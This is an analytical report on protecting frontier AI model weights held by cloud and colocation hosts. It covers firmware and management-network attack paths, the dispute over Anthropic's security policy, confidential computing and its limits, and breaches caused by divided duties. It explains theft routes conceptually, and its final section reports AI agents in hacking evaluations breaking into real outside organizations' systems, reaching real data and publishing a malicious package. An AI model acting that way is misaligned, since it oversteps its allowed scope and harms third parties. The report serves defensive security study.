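The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small always-on computer in each server, offers a way around many of these protections. Guo and Tomlinson explain that administrators can use it to replace firmware, change start-up settings and control what the server loads when it starts. The BMC works independently of the operating system, so the developer's security software, which runs on the operating system, can't see most of what it does. The cloud provider usually runs the network that connects these controllers, because it could hardly maintain thousands of servers without that network.

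Suppose an attacker steals a provider administrator's password, logs in to the management network, finds a server that runs the model and restarts it with altered firmware. The developer's operating system then loads as usual, fetches the key and decrypts the weights into memory that the altered firmware can read. Anthropic requires any employee who wants access to its weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. These controls would not stop this attack, because the attacker never uses an Anthropic account.

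The attack isn't easy. Many servers have a hardware root of trust, a component that checks the firmware before it runs, and the developer can see a restart. But at a site where machines fail every day, one more restart may not attract attention, and the provider often controls the systems that record the results of the firmware check.

Bare-metal service adds another risk because the server's previous customer had full control of the physical machine and may have been able to plant firmware that survives a new operating system and even a new hard drive. The provider has to check and restore the firmware before handing the server to the next customer, who usually cannot tell how well the provider did this.

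The table shows who, besides the developer's own staff, could probably reach the weights if the servers don't use confidential computing. In a managed cloud, the provider also runs the platform that serves the model. The entries are inferences from how each arrangement normally works, and a particular provider may have blocked some of this access.

| Where the weights are | Managed cloud | Bare-metal service | Colocation |
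|---|---|---|---|
| Stored files and checkpoints | Provider's storage and key administrators | Provider's storage staff, if the developer uses its storage | Nobody else, unless backups go to another company |
| Host memory | Provider's platform engineers and repair technicians | Provider's management staff and repair technicians | Remote-hands technicians and anyone who gets into the cage |
| Accelerator memory | Provider's platform engineers; another customer if nobody clears the memory | Provider's management staff; the next customer if nobody clears the memory | Remote-hands technicians, with difficulty |
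| Cluster network | Provider's network engineers | Provider's network engineers | Facility owner's or telecom company's staff where cables leave the cage |
| Failed drives | Provider's technicians and disposal firm | Provider's technicians and disposal firm | Remote-hands technicians and the developer's disposal firm |
| Management plane | Provider | Provider, normally | Developer |

Colocation lets the fewest outsiders reach the weights, but it isn't necessarily the safest choice for every developer. The developer has to run the management plane itself, and a hyperscaler probably has far more practice at this. A developer's badly run management network could be easier to break into than a well-run one at Amazon.

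### The dispute over Anthropic's policy

In November 2025, a critic argued that Anthropic had promised to keep its cloud providers from stealing its weights and couldn't keep that promise. The promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for matching its protections to the danger of its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025. Later that month, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) as a precaution.

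The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic included criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees among these attackers. It excluded state hackers who specifically target the company, along with about ten other groups that have the resources of a state and can devise new kinds of attack.

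*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could reach the weights of Anthropic's Claude models. Customers could use Claude through many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, concluded that copies of the weights must be in many of those companies' data centers. He argued that an executive at one of them could order a corporate espionage team to take a copy. The team could alter the access logs, or divert a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled, and then read the weights out of memory. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for its own providers, so Habryka thought it was probably in breach. He objected that Anthropic's actions didn't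 match its policy, but he did not call the arrangement reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections, without exception, in every environment where it deployed its models, including clouds. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant the cloud providers couldn't take the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the policy's May 2025 amendment dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that the amendment put Habryka's scenario out of scope.

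The amendment changed a footnote about insiders. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's (2026) version history, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A sophisticated insider was anyone who had lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. Critics suspected that Anthropic had narrowed the promise because it couldn't meet the old one. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but also with Anthropic checking its wording before the rules took effect.

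Habryka has the better argument about the wording. The footnote was attached to "internal employees", which most readers would take to mean Anthropic's employees. Karnofsky could answer that the definition depends on access rather than employer, and that a US government definition of insider threats seemed to support him. But that reading would remove most of the promise wherever another company hosts the weights, because nearly everyone who could steal them from inside an Amazon building, from technicians to executives, has lasting access to the machines or can ask for it. Habryka estimated that this reading would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from between 50 and 100 people to between 2,000 and 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights.

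Karnofsky later narrowed his position, writing that he had associated sophisticated insiders with people authorized to access the weights and didn't know why the policy's wording was broader. On this view, a provider's technician who can touch the server but has no permission to see the weights is still an attacker Anthropic promised to stop. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic was meeting that promise, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. So Anthropic's compliance depended on partners' controls that outsiders couldn't inspect.

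Habryka's technical argument is weaker than his reading of the text. Customers can use Claude in a cloud region without the weights being in every data center there, since a provider can forward requests elsewhere. Another participant in the discussion pointed to Nitro, the hardware and software beneath Amazon's virtual servers. Amazon designed it so that no employee, however senior, can log in and read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps in that claim. This makes it much less likely that a curious Amazon administrator could copy the weights remotely. It is weaker evidence that the weights are safe from a well-equipped team that takes a server apart, and it doesn't cover Google's or Microsoft's machines.

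The two sides also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Karnofsky doubted that these companies have teams that steal from partners, or that their executives would approve it. A critic on social media added that it would probably be a crime and could do Microsoft more harm than the weights were worth. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Those are guesses, but even 6% a year is high for the theft of a frontier model. Karnofsky's best point was that ASL-3 was mainly meant to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. A theft by Google would hurt Anthropic's business, but it wouldn't obviously help anyone build a biological weapon.

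### What Anthropic asked of its partners

A separate clause in the same policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". This supports Clinton's statement that cloud deployments get no exception. But the clause required only documentation, which Anthropic didn't have to publish or let an outsider check.

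According to a table in Anthropic's ASL-3 report, the company expected its partners to put equivalent controls in place, including multi-factor login, review of code by several people, role-based access, audit logs, penetration testing and protection against insiders. These would make theft harder for a dishonest technician or a hacker with a stolen password. They would do much less against Habryka's executive, who may have authority over the people who run the controls and read the logs, so a partner's own controls are not much of an independent check on it.

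The report's list of attack routes has another gap under physical attacks, where Anthropic discussed break-ins at offices and the coercion of employees but not break-ins at data centers. It listed attacks on cloud providers under the supply chain. Anthropic may have left the physical security of data centers to its partners, as is usual, because they controlled access to the buildings. But its public account of ASL-3 hardly covers data centers, where the weights are most exposed.

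Anthropic has since begun renting computing power from SpaceX. Habryka's argument applies to that deal at least as well, because a company with a rival model has more reason than most to want access to Claude's weights.

### What developers promise now

Anthropic has replaced the policy that Habryka criticized. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, explains that the old version required particular protections at each level of capability. Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies instead on Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models, and on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public targets rather than firm commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps that structure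 and covers the old safety levels in an appendix of notes. The definition of an insider matters less for compliance than it did in 2025 because fewer firm promises depend on it, but the people with access to the machines are no less of a risk.

In an update dated October 19, 2026, Anthropic (2026) added goals for the physical security of data centers to its roadmap, saying that this security mattered more as it built its own sites and used more bare-metal servers. That makes sense, since in both cases Anthropic takes over work that a cloud provider used to do. A goal for Anthropic's own sites would not specify what Amazon or SpaceX must do at theirs.

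Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. Anthropic's public roadmap (2026) omits some details, partly to avoid helping attackers. The company shows the full version to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in the company's governance. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewer. Such a review could let someone independent examine the security of Anthropic's hosts. But the reviewer might need permission from Amazon or Google to see the evidence, if their contracts with Anthropic keep test results as confidential as CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does.

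For OpenAI, the most detailed public terms are probably CoreWeave's promises in their agreement. CoreWeave made them only to OpenAI, which can waive or renegotiate them without asking the public. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has called for security controls on models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability. Those controls protect rented servers only as far as the provider carries them out.

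The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale to recommend security levels for models that reached certain dangerous capabilities. Google has had less need than OpenAI or Anthropic to worry about the security of outside hosts, because it owns much of the computing it uses. Its rental of GPUs from SpaceX could change that. If Google runs its Gemini models there, any security level it claims for them will also depend on SpaceX's technicians and management network.

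## Can encryption remove the need to trust the host?

Encryption can remove part of the need to trust the host. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing, so a developer can rent a server without giving the provider's staff access to the model weights. The developer withholds the decryption key until the server has proved which hardware and software it is running. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the effect as a separation of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip maker secures it and the customer controls the data. Much of the trust the developer would have placed in the host therefore moves to the chip maker.

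### How the key reaches the chips

With NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the generations used in most published tests, the protected area spans the server's main processor and the GPU. The main processor, made by Intel or AMD, runs the developer's software in a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the provider's software never receives. The GPU has its own protected memory. NVIDIA's protection works only if the main processor supports confidential virtual machines, so a developer on bare-metal servers would have to run its own virtualization layer.

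The process starts in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU. Each chip also gets a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA's root certificate, the company's master credential. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host never see this key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out the later steps by studying an H100, a Hopper GPU.

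When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. It also measures the firmware by calculating a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The GPU combines these fingerprints with its secret key to produce the key that signs its reports, so a GPU that started with different firmware would sign with a different key. The main processor likewise measures the software in the confidential virtual machine at launch.

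The next step is attestation, in which the chips send signed reports of what is running to a program called the verifier. The GPU's report contains 64 measurements. The verifier traces the signature back to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then downloads the approved measurements from NVIDIA and compares them with the report. If any measurement differs, the GPU fails. The verifier must also check the main processor's report against the software that the developer meant to run.

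The weights are stored encrypted, and the developer keeps the decryption key on its own key server. If both reports pass, the key server sends the key to the confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its encrypted memory, then re-encrypts them with a temporary key it shares with the GPU. It passes them to the GPU through ordinary memory, where the host can see only encrypted data, and the GPU decrypts them in its protected memory. NVIDIA says the check normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests.

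The weights have to be in readable form inside the GPU's memory, so the chip blocks the host from reading that memory. Gu and colleagues tested a related barrier by trying to read about four million positions in the H100's control registers from outside. About 8% returned a value in normal mode, compared with only 1,042 positions, or 0.02%, in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what those positions control, and Gu and colleagues asked it to explain them.

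These steps would probably defeat the management-plane attack described earlier, in which an intruder restarts a server with altered firmware. The main processor keeps the virtual machine's memory encrypted even if an attacker controls the host's firmware. If the intruder altered the developer's software instead, the software's measurement would change and the key server would not send the key. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that the GPU also blocks the baseboard management controller from customer data and gives it only basic information about the card's health. Storage administrators and disposal firms would also hold only encrypted files if the developer encrypts its checkpoints before they leave the protected area.

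### Which duties move?

The table compares a provider that runs ordinary servers with one that runs confidential servers. In both cases, the developer is assumed to control its own key server. If the developer instead uses the provider's key service without tying each key to attestation, the provider's administrators may again be able to access the weights.

| Duty | Ordinary servers | Confidential computing |
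|---|---|---|
| Keep the provider's administrators away from the weights | Cloud provider | Chip makers, with the developer checking the reports |
| Hold the decryption key | Often the cloud provider's key service | Developer |
| Decide whether a server may receive the weights | Cloud provider | Developer, using the chip makers' approved measurements |
| Repair flaws in the chips' security | Chip maker writes the fix, cloud provider installs it | The same, but the developer can refuse keys to unrepaired machines |
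| Detect intruders in the software that runs the model | Shared, depending on the service | Mostly the developer |
| Guard the machines and keep them running | Facility owner and cloud provider | Facility owner and cloud provider |

The provider keeps more duties than the table suggests, because a developer can't turn on the protection alone. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list minimum versions of the GPU firmware and the host's operating system, and the provider installs both. The provider also installs security fixes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw in some of its processors that would let a host administrator tamper with a confidential virtual machine. AMD sends customers to their server maker for the fix, so the provider's staff would normally install it. Because the flaw would give those same staff more access, the developer should check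 the firmware version in each report instead of relying on the provider's word.

The chip maker's new duties include guarding the master credentials, signing only sound firmware, keeping the approved measurements current and revoking compromised chips. Mistakes in these duties affect every site that uses the chips. In one case, NVIDIA designed some Hopper GPUs to permanently disable faulty memory channels and keep working. The repair changed the GPU's measurements, so older drivers treated the repaired chips as failures although nobody had tampered with them. A developer that sees a failed check must decide whether to keep the machine out of service while the chip maker investigates. If it waives the check to save time, an attacker could exploit the same waiver.

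Outsiders can examine only part of what they rely on. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's design was largely proprietary and undocumented. They also found that some information about the commands passing between processor and GPU was unencrypted, though the commands themselves were not readable. This exposure is far from a way to steal weights, but the researchers could not judge the path that carries ordinary GPU programs and their data, because NVIDIA has not released the code for it.

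The developer's main new task is to protect the key server, since anyone who controls it can send the key to a machine of their choice. The server also needs strict rules about what it accepts. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode for software engineers that keeps the encryption on but reopens performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what the GPU is doing. According to ACM Queue, the attestation report shows when this mode is on, so the key server can reject it if the developer has configured it to do so.

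Confidential computing also doesn't help if the developer's own software has a weakness. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets into the confidential virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. The provider can see little inside such a machine, so the developer has to monitor it for intrusions. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users want privacy, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators have to protect the data center from harmful code that a customer might run. Confidential computing helps users and model owners but makes the operator's job harder, because the operator can see less of what customers run.

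### What does it cost?

The smallest independently measured performance losses come from inference, the ordinary use of a model. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and Copik of ETH Zurich measured throughput losses of 4–8% on H100 GPUs. The loss shrank as the GPUs handled more simultaneous requests and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) adds that a larger model could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests, so the average loss may understate how much spare capacity a developer has to rent.

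NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance in confidential mode. Its table for B300 servers, from the Blackwell generation, shows throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, so the advertised figure is near the best case. Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran more detailed tests on a server with eight B200s for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if buyers think the performance loss is small, but they also published unflattering results. When a large model gave long answers, the loss was about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. With short answers it reached 14%, and standard software not adapted to confidential mode lost 35–39% on a single GPU.

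The calculations run at nearly full speed. The extra time goes into encrypting data and commands as they pass between chips, so tasks that involve a lot of communication, such as training, lose the most performance. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 10–13% on eight GPUs in most training tests, and one setting made each training step 24% longer.

A frontier training run is much larger, with thousands of machines constantly exchanging data. On the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network, so the data has to go through the main processors. They measured about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU on the encrypted link to the processor, whereas training clusters commonly give each GPU a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second or more. They did not test training across several machines. Confidential mode would probably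 make it too slow for most frontier runs, so a developer using these chips still has to trust its host during training, even if it can protect the finished model.

The developer would normally absorb the cost of computing lost to encryption, since it pays for the machines whether or not encryption slows them. At the rate of Anthropic's initial payments to SpaceX, a 3% loss of computing would be worth about $38 million a month. Under a contract like OpenAI's with CoreWeave, the developer might also have to pay the provider to offer the feature.

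### Can it cover a whole frontier model?

The protected group of GPUs also has to be large enough to hold the model. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs can work in confidential mode singly or in groups of eight, but NVIDIA removed the encryption between GPUs in the larger group to improve performance. Blackwell GPUs encrypt those links, also for up to eight GPUs. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so a 2-terabyte model would not fit. Eight B300s have about 50 percent more, which would hold the weights but leave little room for users' requests. A developer could split the model between several protected servers, but data would then have to travel over the slow route between machines.

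NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, is meant to remove this limit. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, extends confidential computing across the whole rack, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* claims performance close to that of unencrypted computing. The rack has entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. NVIDIA's description of a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. No outside group appears to have published a test of a complete rack.

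| GPU generation | Largest protected group | Links between the GPUs | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted in groups of 8 | Outside researchers, for speed and security |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | NVIDIA, and Asad and Grunseid, for speed only |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | NVIDIA |

Existing sites may not be able to use this protection. The GB200 racks at Abilene belong to the Blackwell generation, but their main processors are NVIDIA's Grace chips, and the protection described in Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper requires an Intel or AMD processor. OpenAI therefore probably can't use it to protect models there, and a government that made it a license condition today might be requiring something the installed machines can't do.

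### Who guards the hardware?

In October 2025, university researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the confidential virtual machines of recent Intel and AMD processors. It requires physical access to the server, so an intruder with only a stolen password could not use it. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said it also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because that attestation relies on the confidential virtual machine. A key server might then approve a machine it should have refused.

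The chip makers did not dispute the result. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack exposed encrypted data, but AMD plans no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for such attacks. Each company sets these exclusions in its threat model, the list of attacks that a product should and should not withstand.

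NVIDIA's threat model excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and "denial of service attacks". But in the same white paper, NVIDIA promises protection against basic physical attacks, including devices that eavesdrop on the server's main memory. Intel and AMD chips protect that memory, and both companies exclude such attacks, so NVIDIA's goal depends on two companies that have not accepted it.

Chip makers sometimes fix flaws that they have declared out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another attack that requires physical access, and AMD began issuing fixes for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* covers a different physical attack and announces no fix. A developer can't count on fixes that the chip maker is free to withhold, and it may have no contract under which to demand them, because the cloud provider usually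 buys the chips. AMD's notice about the October attack disclaims "liability of any kind" and refers customers to their purchase terms.

Confidential computing still shrinks the group of people who could steal the weights. A dishonest administrator could otherwise try from another continent, but with this protection a thief probably needs physical access to the server or a serious flaw in the chips. This would be a large gain against criminals and curious employees, though a state could still recruit a repair technician. The remaining defense also depends more on guards, cameras and repair rules, and at a leased site the facility owner is responsible for much of that work.

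Attestation can't check whether the facility owner is keeping the servers physically secure. A signed report identifies the chip but doesn't show which room it is in, who has opened the server or whether someone has moved it. Each GPU has a unique identity, so the developer could send keys only to chips it knows to be in a guarded building. The provider would have to supply a list of those chips and report every repair and replacement, and someone would have to inspect the servers for tampering. A contract has to assign these physical-security tasks to a named company, just as it would without encryption.

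### The host can still switch it off

Confidential computing protects the weights from theft but does not guarantee that the machines will run. Gu and colleagues note that whoever controls the host can deny service "at will", and Nertney and Mandakolathur give cutting the power or the network connection as examples. The memory keys disappear when the GPU resets, so switching off a server doesn't expose the weights. The developer loses any work since its last checkpoint, however, and needs to keep encrypted checkpoints somewhere the host can't delete them.

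The facility owner can cause the same loss without touching a server, because it usually runs the power and cooling. Overheating could also damage the chips. Guo and Tomlinson's draft recommends confidential computing but leaves the building, power and cooling to separate NIST work, so it does not specify who should protect them.

When the developer takes over the keys, it adds a new way for the service to fail. At a site where machines break down every day, restarted servers regularly need the key, and they can't load the model if the key server is down. The same could happen if the chip maker's service for checking certificates were unavailable. The developer can run spare key servers and store copies of the approved measurements, but then it has to decide how long to trust the stored copies, since a chip maker may have revoked a chip in the meantime.

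## How have divided security duties failed in practice?

No company has publicly reported that a thief reached a frontier model's weights through its landlord or cloud provider. Evidence of how divided duties fail comes from thefts of other data, one experiment on rented servers, and AI agents that attacked outside companies during tests. These cases can't show how often thieves would get model weights in the same way. There have probably been more failures than these, because copying data leaves the original in place, and in several cases the victim learned of the intrusion from someone else.

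The cases involve five kinds of gap:

- A task nobody holds: no company has agreed to do it, often because it falls between two contracts.
- A task that each of two parties thinks the other does.
- Control without duty: a company could prevent the failure, but the contract makes someone else responsible.
- Duty without control: a company has to answer for something it cannot change or check.
- Withheld information: one party knows something that another needs in order to protect itself.

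### Capital One: a duty the customer held

Some failures happen even when the division of duties leaves hardly any gap. In 2019 Paige Thompson copied data on more than 106 million people that Capital One, an American bank, kept on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Thompson had once worked for AWS, but according to International Business Times she got in through the bank's own firewall. Capital One had configured the firewall wrongly, so Thompson could make it pass requests to AWS's metadata service, which gives rented servers temporary login credentials. The firewall's credentials gave access to far more of the bank's storage than a firewall needs. Capital One learned of the theft about four months later, when an outsider emailed a tip.

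Under the shared-responsibility model, both the firewall settings and the access rules were Capital One's job, and its regulators treated them that way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million because the bank had not set up an effective way to assess risks before it moved major operations to the cloud, and was then slow to fix the problems (OCC, 2020). The law firm Willkie's *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations* (2020) dates the move to around 2015, so the bank had about four years to find the weakness before Thompson did.

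The penalty was also a warning to other banks. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes it as the first significant penalty on a bank over a data breach or the OCC's security guidelines. CIO Dive reported that the Federal Reserve gave Capital One's board 90 days to submit a plan for better risk management.

Amazon had a smaller part in the failure. It had designed the metadata service to answer any request from the server, including one that an outsider had tricked the server into making. Only Amazon could change that design, but Capital One was responsible for keeping intruders away from the service. In November 2019 Amazon released a version that is much harder to exploit this way, though customers still had to switch to it. The OCC did not mention Amazon in its announcement, but Amazon was a defendant in the class action that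 Capital One later settled for $190 million.

### Snowflake: control without duty

The Snowflake thefts of 2024 are a clearer example of control without duty. Snowflake runs a cloud service where companies store and analyze large databases. Criminals logged in as its customers' employees and contractors, using passwords collected mostly by malware that copies saved logins from infected computers. Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that investigated, warned roughly 165 organizations that they might be affected. The thieves took AT&T's call and text records for nearly all of its mobile customers.

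Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The affected customers had left old passwords in use, some of them stolen as early as 2020, and had not turned on multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Under the shared-responsibility model, customers were responsible for changing passwords and turning on multi-factor login.

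But Snowflake designed the login page and could have refused password-only logins for everyone. Instead, users had to enroll in multi-factor login one by one, and administrators had no simple setting to make it compulsory. Snowflake added that setting in July 2024, made multi-factor login the default for new accounts that autumn, and then announced that it would phase out password-only logins. It could have taken each of these steps before the thefts. The customers were at fault, but one change by Snowflake would probably have stopped most of the thefts, whereas without it each of the 165 organizations had to secure its own accounts.

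In 2024, US prosecutors charged two men over the thefts. The next year, AT&T agreed to pay $177 million to settle lawsuits over the theft of its data and another data leak. People whose data was stolen also sued Snowflake.

An AI developer could be in the same position as Snowflake's customers. The developer has to decide who may log in to its rented servers, but the provider decides which login methods its system accepts and which are on by default.

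### Colocation portals and defense clouds: duty without control

In February 2023 Resecurity, an American security company, and Bloomberg reported that hackers had obtained logins for the customer-support websites of two of Asia's largest colocation companies, GDS of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres of Singapore. The logins covered about 2,000 customers, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Resecurity said the hackers had logged in to at least five customers' accounts and gained access to GDS's security cameras, many of which had passwords such as "admin12345".

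Colocation customers typically use such websites to request visits, register deliveries and order remote-hands work. A hacker with a customer's login might therefore be able to get a stranger or tampered equipment into the building without attacking the customer's own network. GDS answered that the website handled only minor tasks and that staff normally confirmed requests offline. Offline confirmation would stop most such attempts if staff always did it. ST Telemedia said it had found no unauthorized access or loss of data.

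The customers had a duty to protect the data on their servers, but the colocation companies controlled the website, stored the passwords and ran the cameras. GDS said it had fixed the flaw behind the theft in 2021, yet the two companies did not make customers change their passwords until January 2023, when the logins were already for sale online. Customers could have changed leaked passwords much earlier if they had known about the leak. Neither company is known to have paid a penalty.

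The US Defense Department's cloud had a related problem. In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems. Rules barred foreigners from handling the data directly, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who received the engineers' instructions and typed the commands. The escorts were supposed to prevent sabotage and spying, but many knew far less about the systems than the engineers they supervised. Some told ProPublica they could not judge whether a command was harmful.

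The escorts lacked the skill to carry out their duty, and the Defense Department had too little information to notice. According to ProPublica, the security plan that Microsoft gave the department mentioned escorted access for unscreened staff but not that some of those staff were in foreign countries. Microsoft argued that it had followed the government's rules and had disclosed its use of escorts.

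Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later sent the company a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit of the escort program. The department also banned its cloud suppliers from using staff in China on its systems. ProPublica did not report any theft through the arrangement. The case still matters for model weights, because a developer that checks who can enter a building may know nothing about the engineers who maintain the machines from abroad.

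### Bare-metal firmware: a task nobody held

In 2019 the security company Eclypsium tested what happens to a bare-metal server between one customer and the next. Its researchers rented a server from SoftLayer, IBM's cloud business, made a harmless one-bit change to the firmware of its baseboard management controller, and added a user account to the controller. They returned the server, then rented machines until they got the same one back. The extra account was gone, but the altered firmware was still there. The controller's old logs and administrator password had also survived.

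IBM controlled the machine between rentals, so only IBM could have cleaned it. But its routine for returned servers didn't include rewriting the firmware, the departing customer had no reason to do it, and the new customer didn't know it was necessary. The provider is formally responsible for securing the hardware, but nobody had specified that this included rewriting the firmware between rentals.

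Firmware altered by one IBM customer could remain on a server when IBM gave it to the next. IBM rated this flaw as low severity, while Eclypsium considered it critical. Eclypsium has the better case, because altered firmware can get around the next customer's security software, though IBM was right that nobody was known to have used the flaw. IBM began restoring the factory firmware, erasing the logs and generating new passwords before giving a server to another customer. No regulator was involved and nobody paid a penalty. IBM changed only its own practice, so a developer renting from another provider still has to ask whether that company does the same.

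### Microsoft's stolen key: information one party withheld

When Microsoft cloud email was stolen in 2023, Microsoft both controlled the system and had the duty to secure it, while its customers depended on information that Microsoft sold or did not share. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is probably the most detailed public account of a security failure at a major cloud provider. It was published by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that investigated serious cyber incidents.

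A hacking group linked to the Chinese government obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code used to prove that a user has logged in. Anyone with the key could forge that proof and enter an account without a password. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for company and government accounts too.

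The hackers read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Customers could not have prevented this because they could not replace Microsoft's key or fix its software.

Microsoft's customers needed a premium license to detect the intrusion themselves. The State Department noticed it on June 15, 2023, and told Microsoft the next day. The department's security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", based on a log of who opened which mail. Microsoft included that log only in the premium license, so victims with cheaper licenses could not have seen the same signs. Microsoft had not detected the theft itself, and once it investigated, only Microsoft could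 identify most of the other victims.

Microsoft was also slow to correct a false explanation. In September 2023 it wrote that the hackers had most likely taken the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It soon realized it had no evidence of this and admitted the error to the Board in November, but it did not correct the public statement until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. By then Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Customers who believed the first explanation could have concluded that the problem was understood and over.

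The Cyber Safety Review Board also found that cloud providers do not always announce flaws that they can fix without action by customers. That saves customers unnecessary work but leaves them unable to judge how risky a provider is. An AI developer choosing where to store its weights would want to know about a flaw like Microsoft's even if the provider had already fixed it.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It could recommend changes but not impose fines. One of its recommendations was that cloud providers supply basic security logs at no extra charge. Microsoft had already agreed in July 2023 to give more customers the kind of log that the State Department had used. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American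 telephone companies.

### Who had to contain the AI agents?

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into outside organizations during security tests. The models were agents, able to take many steps on their own, such as running programs and logging in to websites. No outsider stole the models. The incidents raise the question of who was responsible for keeping the agents inside the test.

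Most of the cases involved Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to measure how well their models can hack. Irregular built simulated networks and told the models to find hidden information in them. The networks were supposed to be closed, but some had a working internet connection. One simulated target also had the same name as a real website, and several models attacked the real site.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest case dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find the problem until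 late July. Two of the organizations had not noticed anything before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

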